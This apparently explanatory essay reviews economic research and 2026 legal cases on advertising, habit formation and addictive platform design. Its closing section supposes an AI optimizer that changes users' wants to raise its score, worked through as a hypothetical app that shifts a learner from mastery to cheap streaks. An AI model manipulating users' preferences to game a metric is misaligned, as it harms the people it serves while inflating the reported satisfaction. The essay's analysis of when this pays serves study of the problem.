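Hayek seems right about the individual producer. A company that sells a familiar product can do little to determine what people want, and it often loses money trying. The bakery that wanted its customers to prefer its cheapest loaf would probably do better to skip the campaign, unless it could reach them before they settled on another bread. Galbraith's third premise is more plausible as a claim about producers as a group. Together they have influenced which brands people prefer, how they divide their money between kinds of goods, and probably whether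 they smoke. It is still unclear whether they have made people want more in total. Retail sales during the freeze suggest that they have, but household debt and East German spending show no such effect.

### Whether advertising leaves people less satisfied

Galbraith concluded that people may be no better off at a higher level of production. Surveys of satisfaction might show whether he was right, though sales figures can't. Michel and colleagues combined national advertising spending in 27 European countries from 1980 to 2011 with surveys of about 900,000 people, who rated their life satisfaction on a four-point scale. When advertising spending rose in a country, satisfaction tended to be lower over the next few years. This held after they allowed for national income, unemployment and people's personal circumstances.

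They calculate that if advertising doubled, average satisfaction would fall by 0.09 points, about half the difference that marriage makes. The approximation they use works only for small changes, and their own estimate implies a fall of about 0.07, which would still be a large effect for a whole country. They also find that the apparent benefit of higher national income grows somewhat once they account for advertising. This is the expected result if growth makes people happier but also brings more advertising, which cancels some of the gain.

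This fits Galbraith's conclusion, but it is weak evidence. The sample is much smaller than it looks, because everyone in a country shares the same advertising figure in a given year. Companies also change their advertising for reasons that may affect satisfaction directly, such as an expected recession, and adjusting for national income may not fully correct for this. Oddly, the effect comes mainly from newspapers and magazines. If advertising makes people unhappy by showing them a life they can't afford, television would presumably do it at least as well. Michel and colleagues say they can't establish causation.

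In an experiment running since 2013, Facebook has shown no advertisements in the main feed to a random 0.5 percent of its users. In 2022 Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered 53,083 people in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to stay off Facebook for a month, and told them that some of those who accepted would really be paid (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025). The median user with advertisements would have accepted $31.04, and the median user without them $31.95. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance, though the experiment would probably have detected a difference of more than $3.18.

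Four of the researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and another had recently left, which is a reason to treat the results with caution. But only Meta could have run the experiment, and the researchers are open about their methods. In another result, less favorable to advertising, people who saw ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook, perhaps because they found the feed less interesting or because they had clicked through to a shop.

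The result counts against treating these particular advertisements as bads in Becker and Murphy's sense, things people put up with only to get what comes with them. Quiggin may be right about television commercials but wrong about a feed in which the advertisements look much like everything else. But the result provides little evidence about created wants, because the offers measured how much people valued Facebook, not what the advertisements had led them to buy or how they felt about what they already owned. Someone who replaced a perfectly good phone because of Facebook could still value Facebook at $31. People without advertisements also had friends who saw them, so they may have picked up some of the same wants from those friends.

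Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that advertising might persuade people to buy things they don't need, but their experiment wasn't designed to test this. They would have learned more about Galbraith's argument by comparing how much the two groups, which Meta has had since 2013, spent and what they bought.

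## How a product can raise the demand for itself

A company that advertises mustard has to pay for each attempt to change what people want, and for familiar brands the attempts often lose money. Using some products is enough to make people want more of them. Someone who smokes today will probably want a cigarette more tomorrow than if they hadn't, without seeing another commercial. Economists call this habit formation, and they disagree about whether people who form such habits are making a mistake.

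### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that the addict follows a consistent plan to get the most satisfaction over a lifetime. As in Stigler and Becker's account of advertising, tastes stay fixed, while a stock of past use changes. Each use adds to the stock, which fades over time. A larger stock makes present use more valuable. A smoker therefore craves cigarettes more than a non-smoker does, even if the same formula describes how cigarettes and past smoking affect them both.

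The stock can also directly affect later satisfaction or earnings. An addiction is harmful if the stock lowers them and beneficial if it raises them, as an addiction to jogging might. Rational users add these effects to the price in the shop to get what Becker and Murphy call the full price. If a pack of cigarettes costs $8 and a smoker expects it to do $5 worth of damage later, the full price is $13, and the smoker buys it only if smoking it is worth that much.

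Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if using more of it now leads them to use more later. In the simplest version of their model, this happens when

(r + 2d) × a > b

where r is the rate at which the person discounts the future and d is the rate at which the stock fades. The number a measures how much extra stock raises the value of using a little more, and b measures how quickly the effect of additional stock on the person's life gets worse as the stock grows. Suppose d is 0.5, a is 1 and b is 1.2. For someone who discounts the future by 5 percent a year, the left side is 1.05, so using more now doesn't lead to using more later. For someone who discounts it by 50 percent, the left side is 1.5, so it does. Craving alone is therefore not enough for addiction in this sense, because a patient person may hold back as the expected damage mounts.

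If the effect is strong enough, people whose stock is below a threshold drift toward abstaining, and people above it climb to a high level of use. This would explain why few people smoke just a little, and why people usually end strong addictions abruptly. It also means a temporary event can have permanent effects. Becker and Murphy's example is soldiers who took up heroin under the stress of the Vietnam War. Most stopped after coming home, but some continued.

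The theory implies that users make no mistake only if they know how today's use will affect their later wants and well-being. They must also weigh the present against the future consistently, so that they still want to follow their plans when the time comes. If both conditions hold, users have chosen to accept the later harm, and a government has reason to tax the product only for the harm it does to others.

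Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are already unhappy, for instance after a divorce, and would be unhappier without the product. That may be true of many people who drink after a bereavement. But people with an established habit would suffer from losing it even if starting was a mistake, so this suffering is poor evidence that they chose well.

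### People who favor the present

Smokers seem to look ahead. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, Gruber and Köszegi (2001) studied American state cigarette tax increases that had passed but not yet taken effect. Using birth records, which show how much new mothers smoked, they found that smoking fell after a state passed an increase but before the price rose. People who ignored the future wouldn't have reacted until they had to pay more.

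But people can look ahead and still fail to follow their plans. Gruber and Köszegi assume that people have a present bias, meaning they give extra weight to the present. Suppose someone counts everything after the current month at 90 percent of its value. Today they would decline a cigarette next month that would bring $10 of pleasure and $10.50 of later harm, because both amounts are discounted equally and the harm is larger. When next month arrives, the pleasure counts in full and the harm counts as only $9.45, so they smoke. This is a self-control problem because they consume more than they would have chosen in advance.

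Some evidence suggests that smokers have this problem. In one study that Gruber and Köszegi cite, people trying to quit tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit. Someone who could trust themselves to follow their plans would have no reason to do this. Many people also don't foresee the problem. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 percent of that group had quit by then.

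Gruber and Köszegi couldn't use their data to tell their model apart from Becker and Murphy's, because in both models smokers cut back when they expect prices to rise. Yet the two models have very different implications for policy. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that the life a smoker loses per pack is worth about $30. Someone with the modest present bias in the example ignores roughly a tenth of that, or $3. Because smokers who know about their problem already hold back somewhat, the best corrective tax is lower than $3, but still at least $1 a pack.

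This conclusion judges people by the preferences they have when they plan ahead. One could object that their preferences when they want a cigarette should count just as much. Gruber and Köszegi have a good answer, at least for a small tax whose revenue goes back to smokers. In their model, each month's self loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less and gains more from later selves' restraint, so every self is better off.

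O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, examine how people's awareness of their own self-control problems affects addiction. Awareness can make people less likely to resist, because someone who is sure they will give in next week may see no point in resisting now. But it can also give them a reason to resist now, so that next week's temptation will be weaker. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that in realistic conditions, self-control problems are a plausible cause of severely harmful addictions only when people are at least partly unaware of those problems.

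### Wanting more and enjoying less

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, people can also want a product more while getting less out of it. Suppose each use adds 1 to a person's stock of past use, and half the stock fades each period before new use is added. Someone who uses the product every period ends up with a stock of about 2. A new user, with a stock of 0, gets 2 units of satisfaction from using the product and 0 from abstaining. Each unit of stock lowers satisfaction by 2 if the person uses the product and by 5 if they abstain. At a stock of 2, satisfaction is therefore −2 from using the product and −10 from abstaining, so the advantage of using it has grown from 2 to 8.

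| | Satisfaction from using | Satisfaction from abstaining | Gain from using |
|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Regular user | −2 | −10 | 8 |

The strength of the temptation depends on the last column, which has quadrupled. The user used to be better off than someone who never tried the product, but is now worse off. Going without has become worse, as it did when the advertisement made an old phone embarrassing, so a purchase doesn't show that the buyer is better off than if they had never started.

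A regular user who stops loses 10 units in the first period, 5 in the next, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. A user who continues loses 2 units each period, so anyone with more than ten periods ahead would do better to stop. But suppose the user gives losses in later periods only 70 percent of their full weight. The loss from stopping now then seems to be 10 plus 70 percent of 10, or 17. The loss from using the product once more and stopping next period seems to be 2 plus 70 percent of 20, or 16. The user decides to stop next period, but then faces the same choice and delays again. After 100 periods, they will have lost 200 units instead of 20, although they always meant to quit soon. A user who knew they would keep delaying would compare 17 with the loss from never stopping, and would probably quit now.

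In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) use "addiction" only for habit formation combined with self-control problems, and point out that a habit alone may reflect learning that benefits the user. They attribute about 31 percent of their participants' social media use to self-control problems amplified by habit, but add that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it.

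### How much a stronger habit is worth

For a designer, the strength of a habit is one more thing to adjust. Imagine users who don't look ahead at all, and whose use in each period is

4 + g × stock

where g is the strength of the habit. As before, half the stock fades each period before new use is added. A new user has no stock and consumes 4, whatever g is. If g is 0.25, use in the second period is 4 + 0.25 × 4, or 5. It keeps rising more and more slowly until it settles at 8, where the stock is 16 and the 8 units that fade each period equal the 8 units that the person adds.

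The designer could improve the product so that new users consume 4.4 instead of 4, or keep its quality the same and raise g to 0.375.

| Period | Original product | Better product | Stronger habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5.75 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Long run | 8 | 8.8 | 16 |

The better product gets more use in the first period and the same amount in the second, but in the long run the stronger habit produces almost twice as much. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a 10 percent improvement in the product against a 50 percent increase in g, but even a 50 percent improvement in the product would raise long-run use only to 12.

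Long-run use is 4 ÷ (1 − 2g), so the same proportional increase in g matters more when g is already high. When g is 0.25, raising it by 10 percent has about the same effect on long-run use as making the product 10 percent better. When g is 0.375, raising it by 10 percent increases long-run use from 16 to about 23, while making the product 10 percent better increases it only to 17.6. A designer whose product is already habit-forming therefore gains the most from making it more habit-forming. If g reaches 0.5, use never levels off and grows until the person runs out of time or money.

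These users are simpler than real people, who might foresee harm from the habit and use less or never start. A mustard maker may also have no way to raise g, but a software maker has more possible ways. *Addictive Platform Features and Digital Addiction* (Harpenau, Taş and Wiewiorra, 2025) lists autoplay, infinite scrolling, push notifications and personalized recommendations among the features that platforms use to increase the time people spend on them.

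Usage figures alone don't show whether a change to a product has helped its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a model in which engagement can rise because a platform's content has become more valuable to users, but can also rise at their expense.

### Cheap starts and contracts

A seller gains nothing from a habit until people start using the product. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, the person who counts later periods at 70 percent and has never used the product expects to use it once and stop. The first use would bring 2 units of satisfaction now and take away 10 later, which they count as 7, so they decline. A gift worth just over 5 would persuade them. In the next period, because a habit has begun to form, a gift of just over 2 is enough, and in the third, just over 0.5. From the fourth period on they need no gift, provided they did not expect the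 later gifts.

The seller has spent about 7.5 on gifts. As the habit approaches its full strength, the seller can charge up to almost 1 per period. If the product costs nothing to make, the seller recovers the 7.5 after about nine periods of charging. Someone who gave the future its full weight would refuse the same offers, because the first use would bring them only about 7, including the gift, and they would lose 10 later. The free cigarettes that the tobacco company gave the student would be profitable in the same way if the student was naive enough.

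Sellers can also write a low starting price into a contract. *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) studies a firm that sells a habit-forming service and sets all its prices in advance. If customers understand how their use will grow, the firm does best by charging them what each unit costs to supply, plus a fixed fee. If they don't, it prices the first units below cost and later units above cost, which Triviza calls "bargain then rip-off". These customers underestimate how likely they are to want the later units, so the high prices of those units don't deter them from signing. Many mobile phone plans are priced this way, with a monthly allowance followed by expensive extra use.

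The contract doesn't always hurt the customer. If the habit mainly makes the service more enjoyable, customers who don't foresee this undervalue the contract, and the fixed fee captures only part of what they gain. If the habit mainly makes going without the service painful, customers who don't foresee this overvalue the contract, and the firm can exploit them.

Triviza compares the model with work by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, who studied contracts for people with self-control problems. For things people put off, such as exercise, firms charge less per visit than it costs them and make up the difference with a membership fee. People who know they procrastinate may want this contract because cheap visits encourage them to go. Those who don't know may sign because they overestimate how often they will go. For immediate pleasures with delayed costs, such as shopping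 on credit, firms charge above cost for use. In both cases, firms gain from delayed fees and from making it costly to leave. Poor self-control can therefore lead a firm to encourage use or to profit from people who rarely turn up, depending on what it sells.

### Whether competition makes products less addictive

Hayek expected competition to limit any one seller's influence over consumers. In Triviza's model, even perfect competition doesn't remove the "bargain then rip-off" pricing. It lowers only the fixed fee, so customers pay less in total.

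*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models platforms that choose how addictive to be. The platforms are free to use and earn money from the time people spend on them. A more addictive platform is less worth joining, but each extra minute on it is more tempting once people have joined. In one example, the satisfaction from a platform is 1 − e^(−(t − d)), where t is hours spent and d is addictiveness, and the user gives up 0.5 in satisfaction from other activities for each hour spent. When d is 0, someone who has joined one platform spends about 42 minutes on it. The table shows what happens when the user has only 36 minutes available and when they have 60.

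| Time available | Platforms | Addictiveness of each | Total time spent | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | One | 0 | 36 minutes | 0.15 |
| 36 minutes | Two | 0.07 | 36 minutes | 0.11 |
| 60 minutes | One | 0.31 | 60 minutes | 0 |
| 60 minutes | Two | 0.16 | 60 minutes | 0.07 |

When a user has little time to spend, a single platform gets all of it and has no reason to be addictive. Two platforms have to share that time, so each makes itself addictive to take minutes from the other. The user would gain 0.22 from having two harmless platforms, but this competition leaves the user worse off than with one. When the user has more time, a single platform makes itself so addictive that the user is only just willing to join. A rival then helps, because the user can leave the worse platform for the other.

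Competition can raise or lower platforms' addictiveness, depending on several assumptions. If people could join only one platform, competition would drive addictiveness to zero. If addictive features are expensive enough to develop, competition makes platforms more addictive however much time people have, and the platforms would earn more if they agreed to limit addictiveness. Limiting users' time can also reduce addictiveness, but users won't gain this benefit by limiting themselves individually, because one user's limit doesn't change a platform's design.

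The model's most important assumption is probably that people know how addictive each platform is before they join, even though they can't control their use afterwards. Competition helps only because people avoid platforms that would treat them badly. If people didn't know this in advance, platforms would have little reason to make themselves less addictive, and they would still compete for people's time.

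A platform's incentive to make its product addictive also depends on how it earns money. Ichihashi and Kim find that platforms choose no addictiveness at all if they charge a flat fee for access instead of selling attention, because extra minutes of use earn them nothing. Users aren't always better off, since the fee may hurt them more than the addictive features would have. Advertising revenue can also weaken the incentive to improve a product. In the model of *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), a general rise in the profit from advertisements discourages a platform from investing in the quality of its content.

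A rival's addictiveness can also have a good side effect. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes an Instagram competitor that switches to extremely addictive content. This drives some of the competitor's users away, but Instagram may respond by showing fewer advertisements to win back people's time.

Competition among cigarette manufacturers can do harm just by lowering prices. *Cigarette Taxes with Endogenous Addictiveness* assumes a single manufacturer, whose market power raises prices and so counteracts the excessive smoking that self-control problems cause. Several competing manufacturers would probably charge less and sell more cigarettes.

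In principle, competing firms could also sell people tools for resisting their habits. Gruber and Köszegi doubt that such tools would work well for smoking, because other firms could profit by selling ways around them. If one company sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could sell a drug that relieved the pain, and a customer who bought the injection might later buy the drug.

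## What experiments and court cases show about addictive design

Economists can describe a product that makes people want more of it while they enjoy it less, but usage figures can't show whether a particular product fits that description. Researchers can learn more by paying people to use the product less or by giving them a way to limit their own use. Lawyers have used internal documents and testimony to address a similar question, and in March 2026 an American jury decided a social media addiction case for the first time.

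### Paying people to put down their phones

In 2020 Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers because participants found these especially tempting. They tested separately for habit formation and self-control problems, which together make up addiction as economists define it.

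In a test for habit, a randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants for three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the next three. Without any habit, their use should have returned to normal immediately.

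The payments also tested Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, because the researchers announced them three weeks in advance. People who took their habit into account would have started cutting back at once, since a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. Participants cut back only 12 percent as much as the researchers' model predicts for people who fully consider their habits, and they may not have cut back at all. Yet they correctly predicted that they would use the apps less even after the payments ended, so they seem to have understood the habit but ignored it when deciding how much to use the apps.

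To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people who reached a limit couldn't immediately override it. The tool was optional, but 78 percent of those who had it set limits that restricted their use, and kept doing so into the final weeks. Use in the group given the tool fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks.

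People without the tool underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. The error was only 4 percent, so most people seem to know roughly how much they will give in.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems would account for about 22 minutes of use a day if habit played no part. But giving in to temptation one day makes it stronger the next. When their model includes this effect, the figure rises to 48 minutes, or 31 percent of use. The 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to price. The effect also varies widely between people, with an estimated increase of less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

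The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so popular. The researchers guided people through choosing their limits, and think the tool would have had less effect without this help. But the estimate rises when they adjust the sample to resemble the American population.

The experiment changed payments and limits but not the apps, which is a more serious limitation for judging design. It shows that people use social media more than they would choose to in advance, but not how much of the excess is due to autoplay or infinite scrolling. People can also spend more time than they planned on things without these features, such as a good thriller.

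### What the overuse costs

In their June 2026 reassessment, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 every three weeks, or about $80 a year. Across 254 million American users, that is $20.3 billion a year. The loss is small relative to the time involved, at less than 30 cents an hour for 48 minutes a day. Overused time still has some value, because the first minute past someone's planned limit is worth almost as much to them as what they would have done instead.

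The same researchers cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. By these estimates, overuse reduces the benefit people get from social media but does not come close to eliminating it.

The survey results are also modest. People who were paid to cut back used social media for an hour less a day and reported slightly better well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't clearly change, though a few weeks may be too short for such effects to appear.

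### Staying because everyone else does

Large estimates of consumer surplus usually come from asking people how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an experiment with real money at stake, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues also asked American college students how much they would value having everyone at their university leave, themselves included. On average, users wanted $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed, and $47 to deactivate Instagram. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. The researchers estimate that 64 percent of active TikTok users and 48 percent of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform didn't exist.

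These answers are consistent if part of the $59 compensates students for being left out. A student who quits alone misses the jokes and perhaps the invitations, but would miss less if everyone quit. The platform has made it worse to go without it, just as the advertisement made it worse to own an old phone, and the usual measure counts this as a benefit. The estimate of $50 billion to $300 billion may therefore be much too high.

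The students were valuing a situation that few of them had experienced, and they might have felt differently after a month without TikTok. Their answers are also weak evidence of addiction, because someone with perfect self-control and no habit can be caught in the same trap. But the two problems can reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues point out that one person's overuse may make it harder for their friends to stay away, and the friends then form habits of their own.

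### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Critics object to calling heavy use of social media an addiction. The DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, lists gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction but doesn't include social media addiction. Researchers in different fields also disagree about how to define social media addiction.

The economists' definition of addiction has no threshold. Someone who scrolls for five minutes longer than planned each night, and finds the habit slightly harder to break each week, counts as slightly addicted. The 31 percent is a share of time, not of users. Questionnaires can also count ordinary habits as signs of addiction. In the 2020 experiment, 84 percent of participants often or always showed at least one sign of what the researchers call moderate addiction. One of the signs was checking the phone immediately after waking, which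 many people do to turn off the alarm. A test that finds signs of addiction in so many people is not very useful for identifying those who need help.

Defenders of the word "addiction" can reply that gambling involves no drug either, and that 41 percent of participants had at least one sign of more severe addiction. Smokers also respond to prices, which weakens the objection critics might raise that real addicts wouldn't cut their use by 39 percent for $2.50 an hour. The word probably does the most harm when people use it in the everyday sense, for someone who can hardly stop, but their evidence fits only the economists' weaker definition.

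### How cigarette makers used nicotine

Cigarettes are the best-documented case of companies designing a product for repeated use. In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. Lawsuits then brought out millions of pages of company files. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, had written that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The company later developed a tobacco plant with about twice the usual nicotine. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major companies had designed their cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction.

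The files also describe how the desire to smoke develops. Claude Teague, a researcher at R. J. Reynolds, wrote in 1973 that people who don't yet smoke have no need for the physical effects and may find them unpleasant. He thought they start for psychological reasons, such as wanting to fit in, and that these reasons have to keep them smoking until they do it for the physical satisfaction.

Later experiments varied the design itself. In *Randomized Trial of Reduced-Nicotine Standards for Cigarettes*, Donny and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 840 smokers to cigarettes with different nicotine levels for six weeks. By the end, those given cigarettes with an ordinary amount of nicotine were smoking about 21 a day, while those given the least nicotine were smoking about 15. A comparable experiment on social media would remove autoplay or endless scrolling from some people's apps for several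 weeks. Platforms constantly compare versions of their apps, but outside researchers rarely see the results.

This testing also means that a platform could become addictive without anyone writing a memo like Yeaman's, just as the canteens' soup became saltier without anyone planning it. Incriminating documents are good evidence of intent, but a lack of them wouldn't show that a product is harmless.

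### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley G.M., said she became addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this worsened her mental health struggles. On March 25, 2026, the jury found that Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Instagram, had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers. It awarded her $6 million. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that half of this was punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

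Meta and Google asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. They relied partly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kuhl refused on June 9. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that she held that Section 230 doesn't cover the companies' own design choices, and noted that the jurors had received repeated instructions not to consider content. Meta appealed in July, and Fortune (2026) reports that YouTube appealed less than a week later.

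Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and a few test cases are meant to help both sides estimate what the rest might be worth. The second Los Angeles test case ended without a verdict; the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the plaintiff settled with every defendant except Meta and then dropped the lawsuit.

### What a verdict establishes about causes

The jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. Under California law, a substantial factor has to be more than trivial but doesn't have to be the only cause, and jurors only need to think it more likely than not that the negligence was such a factor. The verdict therefore doesn't rule out that the plaintiff had serious difficulties for other reasons.

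Kuhl's ruling establishes less than the verdict, because a judge who is asked to throw out a verdict decides only whether the evidence could support it, not whether the jury was right. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents the plaintiff, quotes Kuhl as finding the evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that Kuhl included "social media addiction" among the harms, but a court's use of the term doesn't settle the dispute among psychiatrists.

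A verdict about one person is also weak evidence about the average user. Suppose Instagram seriously harms 1 percent of teenagers and slightly benefits the other 99 percent. The average effect might be zero, but a jury could be right to award damages to one of the teenagers who were harmed. So the verdict is consistent with experiments that find small average effects.

One person's history also can't show how much of the effect came from autoplay, notifications or the videos themselves. Telling jurors to ignore content makes sense given Section 230, but in practice the effect of a design feature depends on the content it delivers. An endless feed would keep few children awake if the videos bored them.

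### The states' settlement and the European findings

The larger case against Meta opened in federal court in California on August 18, 2026, and ended eight days later, before a verdict, when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, depending on whether TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube agree to similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). The judge quickly approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

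Meta's settlement will limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block their access from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The daily limit drops to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. This condition fits the models of competition between platforms, in which a platform that restrains itself alone loses users' time to its rivals.

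The settlement provides no evidence about causation, since Meta admitted no wrongdoing and companies often settle cases they might have won. It also stopped more evidence from coming out. Holly Grosshans of the advocacy group Common Sense Media told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that Meta had faced the risk of more damaging documents becoming public, and that the group would have preferred the trial to continue. Losing access to such documents may be a real loss, given how much historians learned from the tobacco companies' files. Other critics think the states obtained changes that courts would have struck down if a law had required them. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology worries that checking ages will mean collecting more data on every user.

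The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, so regulators don't have to show that a platform harmed any particular person. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission concluded in February that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risks of infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations. It reached a similar conclusion about Meta in July, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). If it confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

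The Commission says that TikTok's and Meta's tools for managing time are easy to dismiss. The 2020 experiment gives this some support, since the limits that reduced people's use were mostly ones they couldn't immediately override. The Commission's claim that the platforms' design features shift the brain into "autopilot mode" is harder to assess because it is more a metaphor than a measurement. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis of the Meta decision is contestable and that the decision is best understood as strategic and symbolic.

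In November the Commission also objected to how TikTok's feed responds to what people watch. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" in which someone who watches videos about sadness or isolation gets more of them. Unlike the complaint the Los Angeles jury heard, this one treats design and content as a single cause.

### Exploiting a weakness and creating a want

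The states had accused Meta of designing its platforms to "exploit young users' vulnerabilities", in the words of the Illinois Attorney General's Office. Exploiting a vulnerability is different from creating a want, although people often call both "addictive design".

A product exploits a weakness when it gets people to act against wants they still have. Someone who means to go to sleep at eleven but watches videos until one still wants to sleep, and might be grateful if the app shut itself off. A product creates a want when it makes people seek something they would not otherwise have sought, even after the immediate temptation has gone. Piano lessons can do this without exploiting a weakness, while a phone contract with a cheap allowance and expensive extra use can exploit poor foresight without changing what anyone wants. Cigarettes do both, since people who have never smoked don't crave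 nicotine, and many who do crave it wish they could quit.

Social media has exploited a weakness, at least among the adults in the 2020 experiment, because so many of them chose to limit their own use. The evidence that it creates wants is weaker. When the payments stopped, about two thirds of the reduction disappeared within three weeks, so most of what drew people to the apps didn't depend on how much they had used them recently. They may have wanted company, gossip and entertainment, as people did long before Facebook. But three weeks of cutting back may do little to a habit that took ten years to form, so the experiment could easily underestimate how much of the demand the platforms created.

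Exploitation is also easier to criticize than the creation of new wants, because critics can judge it by plans that the users made and still hold. Someone who objects to a created want has to decide whether to judge it by the users' old wants or their new ones.

Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to apply this standard to individual features. They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time in the future. By this test, autoplay at one in the morning is probably more addictive than personalized recommendations, which may be mostly engaging. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that users dislike the chronological feed that Meta must now offer teenagers as an alternative, and are unlikely to choose it.

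The settlement may eventually provide some evidence about created wants, because teenagers who grow up with a two-hour limit will lose that limit when they turn 18. If Instagram only exploits a weakness, they should soon use it as much as people who never had a limit. If using it at 15 creates a lasting want, they should use it less than those people for years, much as people who didn't have television in their late teens seem to have been less likely to become smokers.

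## When changing the customer pays better than serving the customer

Galbraith never worked out when a bakery would do better to change its customers' tastes than to bake the bread they already like. AI researchers have tried to answer the same kind of question, because they need to predict how AI systems will pursue a score. Their arguments differ in detail, but the general idea is that an optimizer will change people's wants instead of serving them if four conditions hold:

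1. The supplier can influence what people want.
2. The score depends on the wants people have after the supplier has influenced them.
3. Some wants are cheaper to satisfy than others, or earn a higher score for the same effort.
4. The optimizer's search reaches far enough ahead for the change to pay for itself, or someone selects among designs in a way that has the same effect.

### A language learner and an app

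A hypothetical app has a user who wants to master Portuguese. Good lessons earn the app a satisfaction score of 7 a month and cost it 3 in the same units, which leaves 4. The app could instead get the user to care about daily streaks, or unbroken runs of days on which they open the app. A user who wants streaks gives the app 9.5 a month, and streaks cost only 1 to provide, which leaves 8.5. Getting the user to want streaks instead of mastery has a one-time cost of 12, perhaps for prizes and annoying reminders.

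Over T months, serving the learner's original wish yields 4T, and changing that wish yields 8.5T − 12. The last column of the table shows how much streaks are worth when judged by the original wish. Someone who wants to master Portuguese values them at only 1, which just covers the cost of the streaks.

| Months | Serving the original wish | Shifting the wish | Shifting, judged by the original wish |
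|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3.5 | −12 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | −12 |
| 3 | 12 | 13.5 | −12 |
| 12 | 48 | 90 | −12 |

Changing the customer does better than serving the customer from the third month on. The app would record a rise in satisfaction from 7 to 9.5, just as the monopolist recorded a rise when it surveyed its customers before and after a campaign.

Shifting the learner's wish doesn't pay if any one of the four conditions is missing. If the app scores itself by the original wish, it never recovers the 12. It also never recovers the 12 if the learner can't be talked out of wanting to master Portuguese, because streaks still score 1. If both wishes left the app 4 a month, it would spend the 12 for nothing. And an app that looks only two months ahead will teach Portuguese, because teaching leaves it 8 over that time and shifting leaves it 5.

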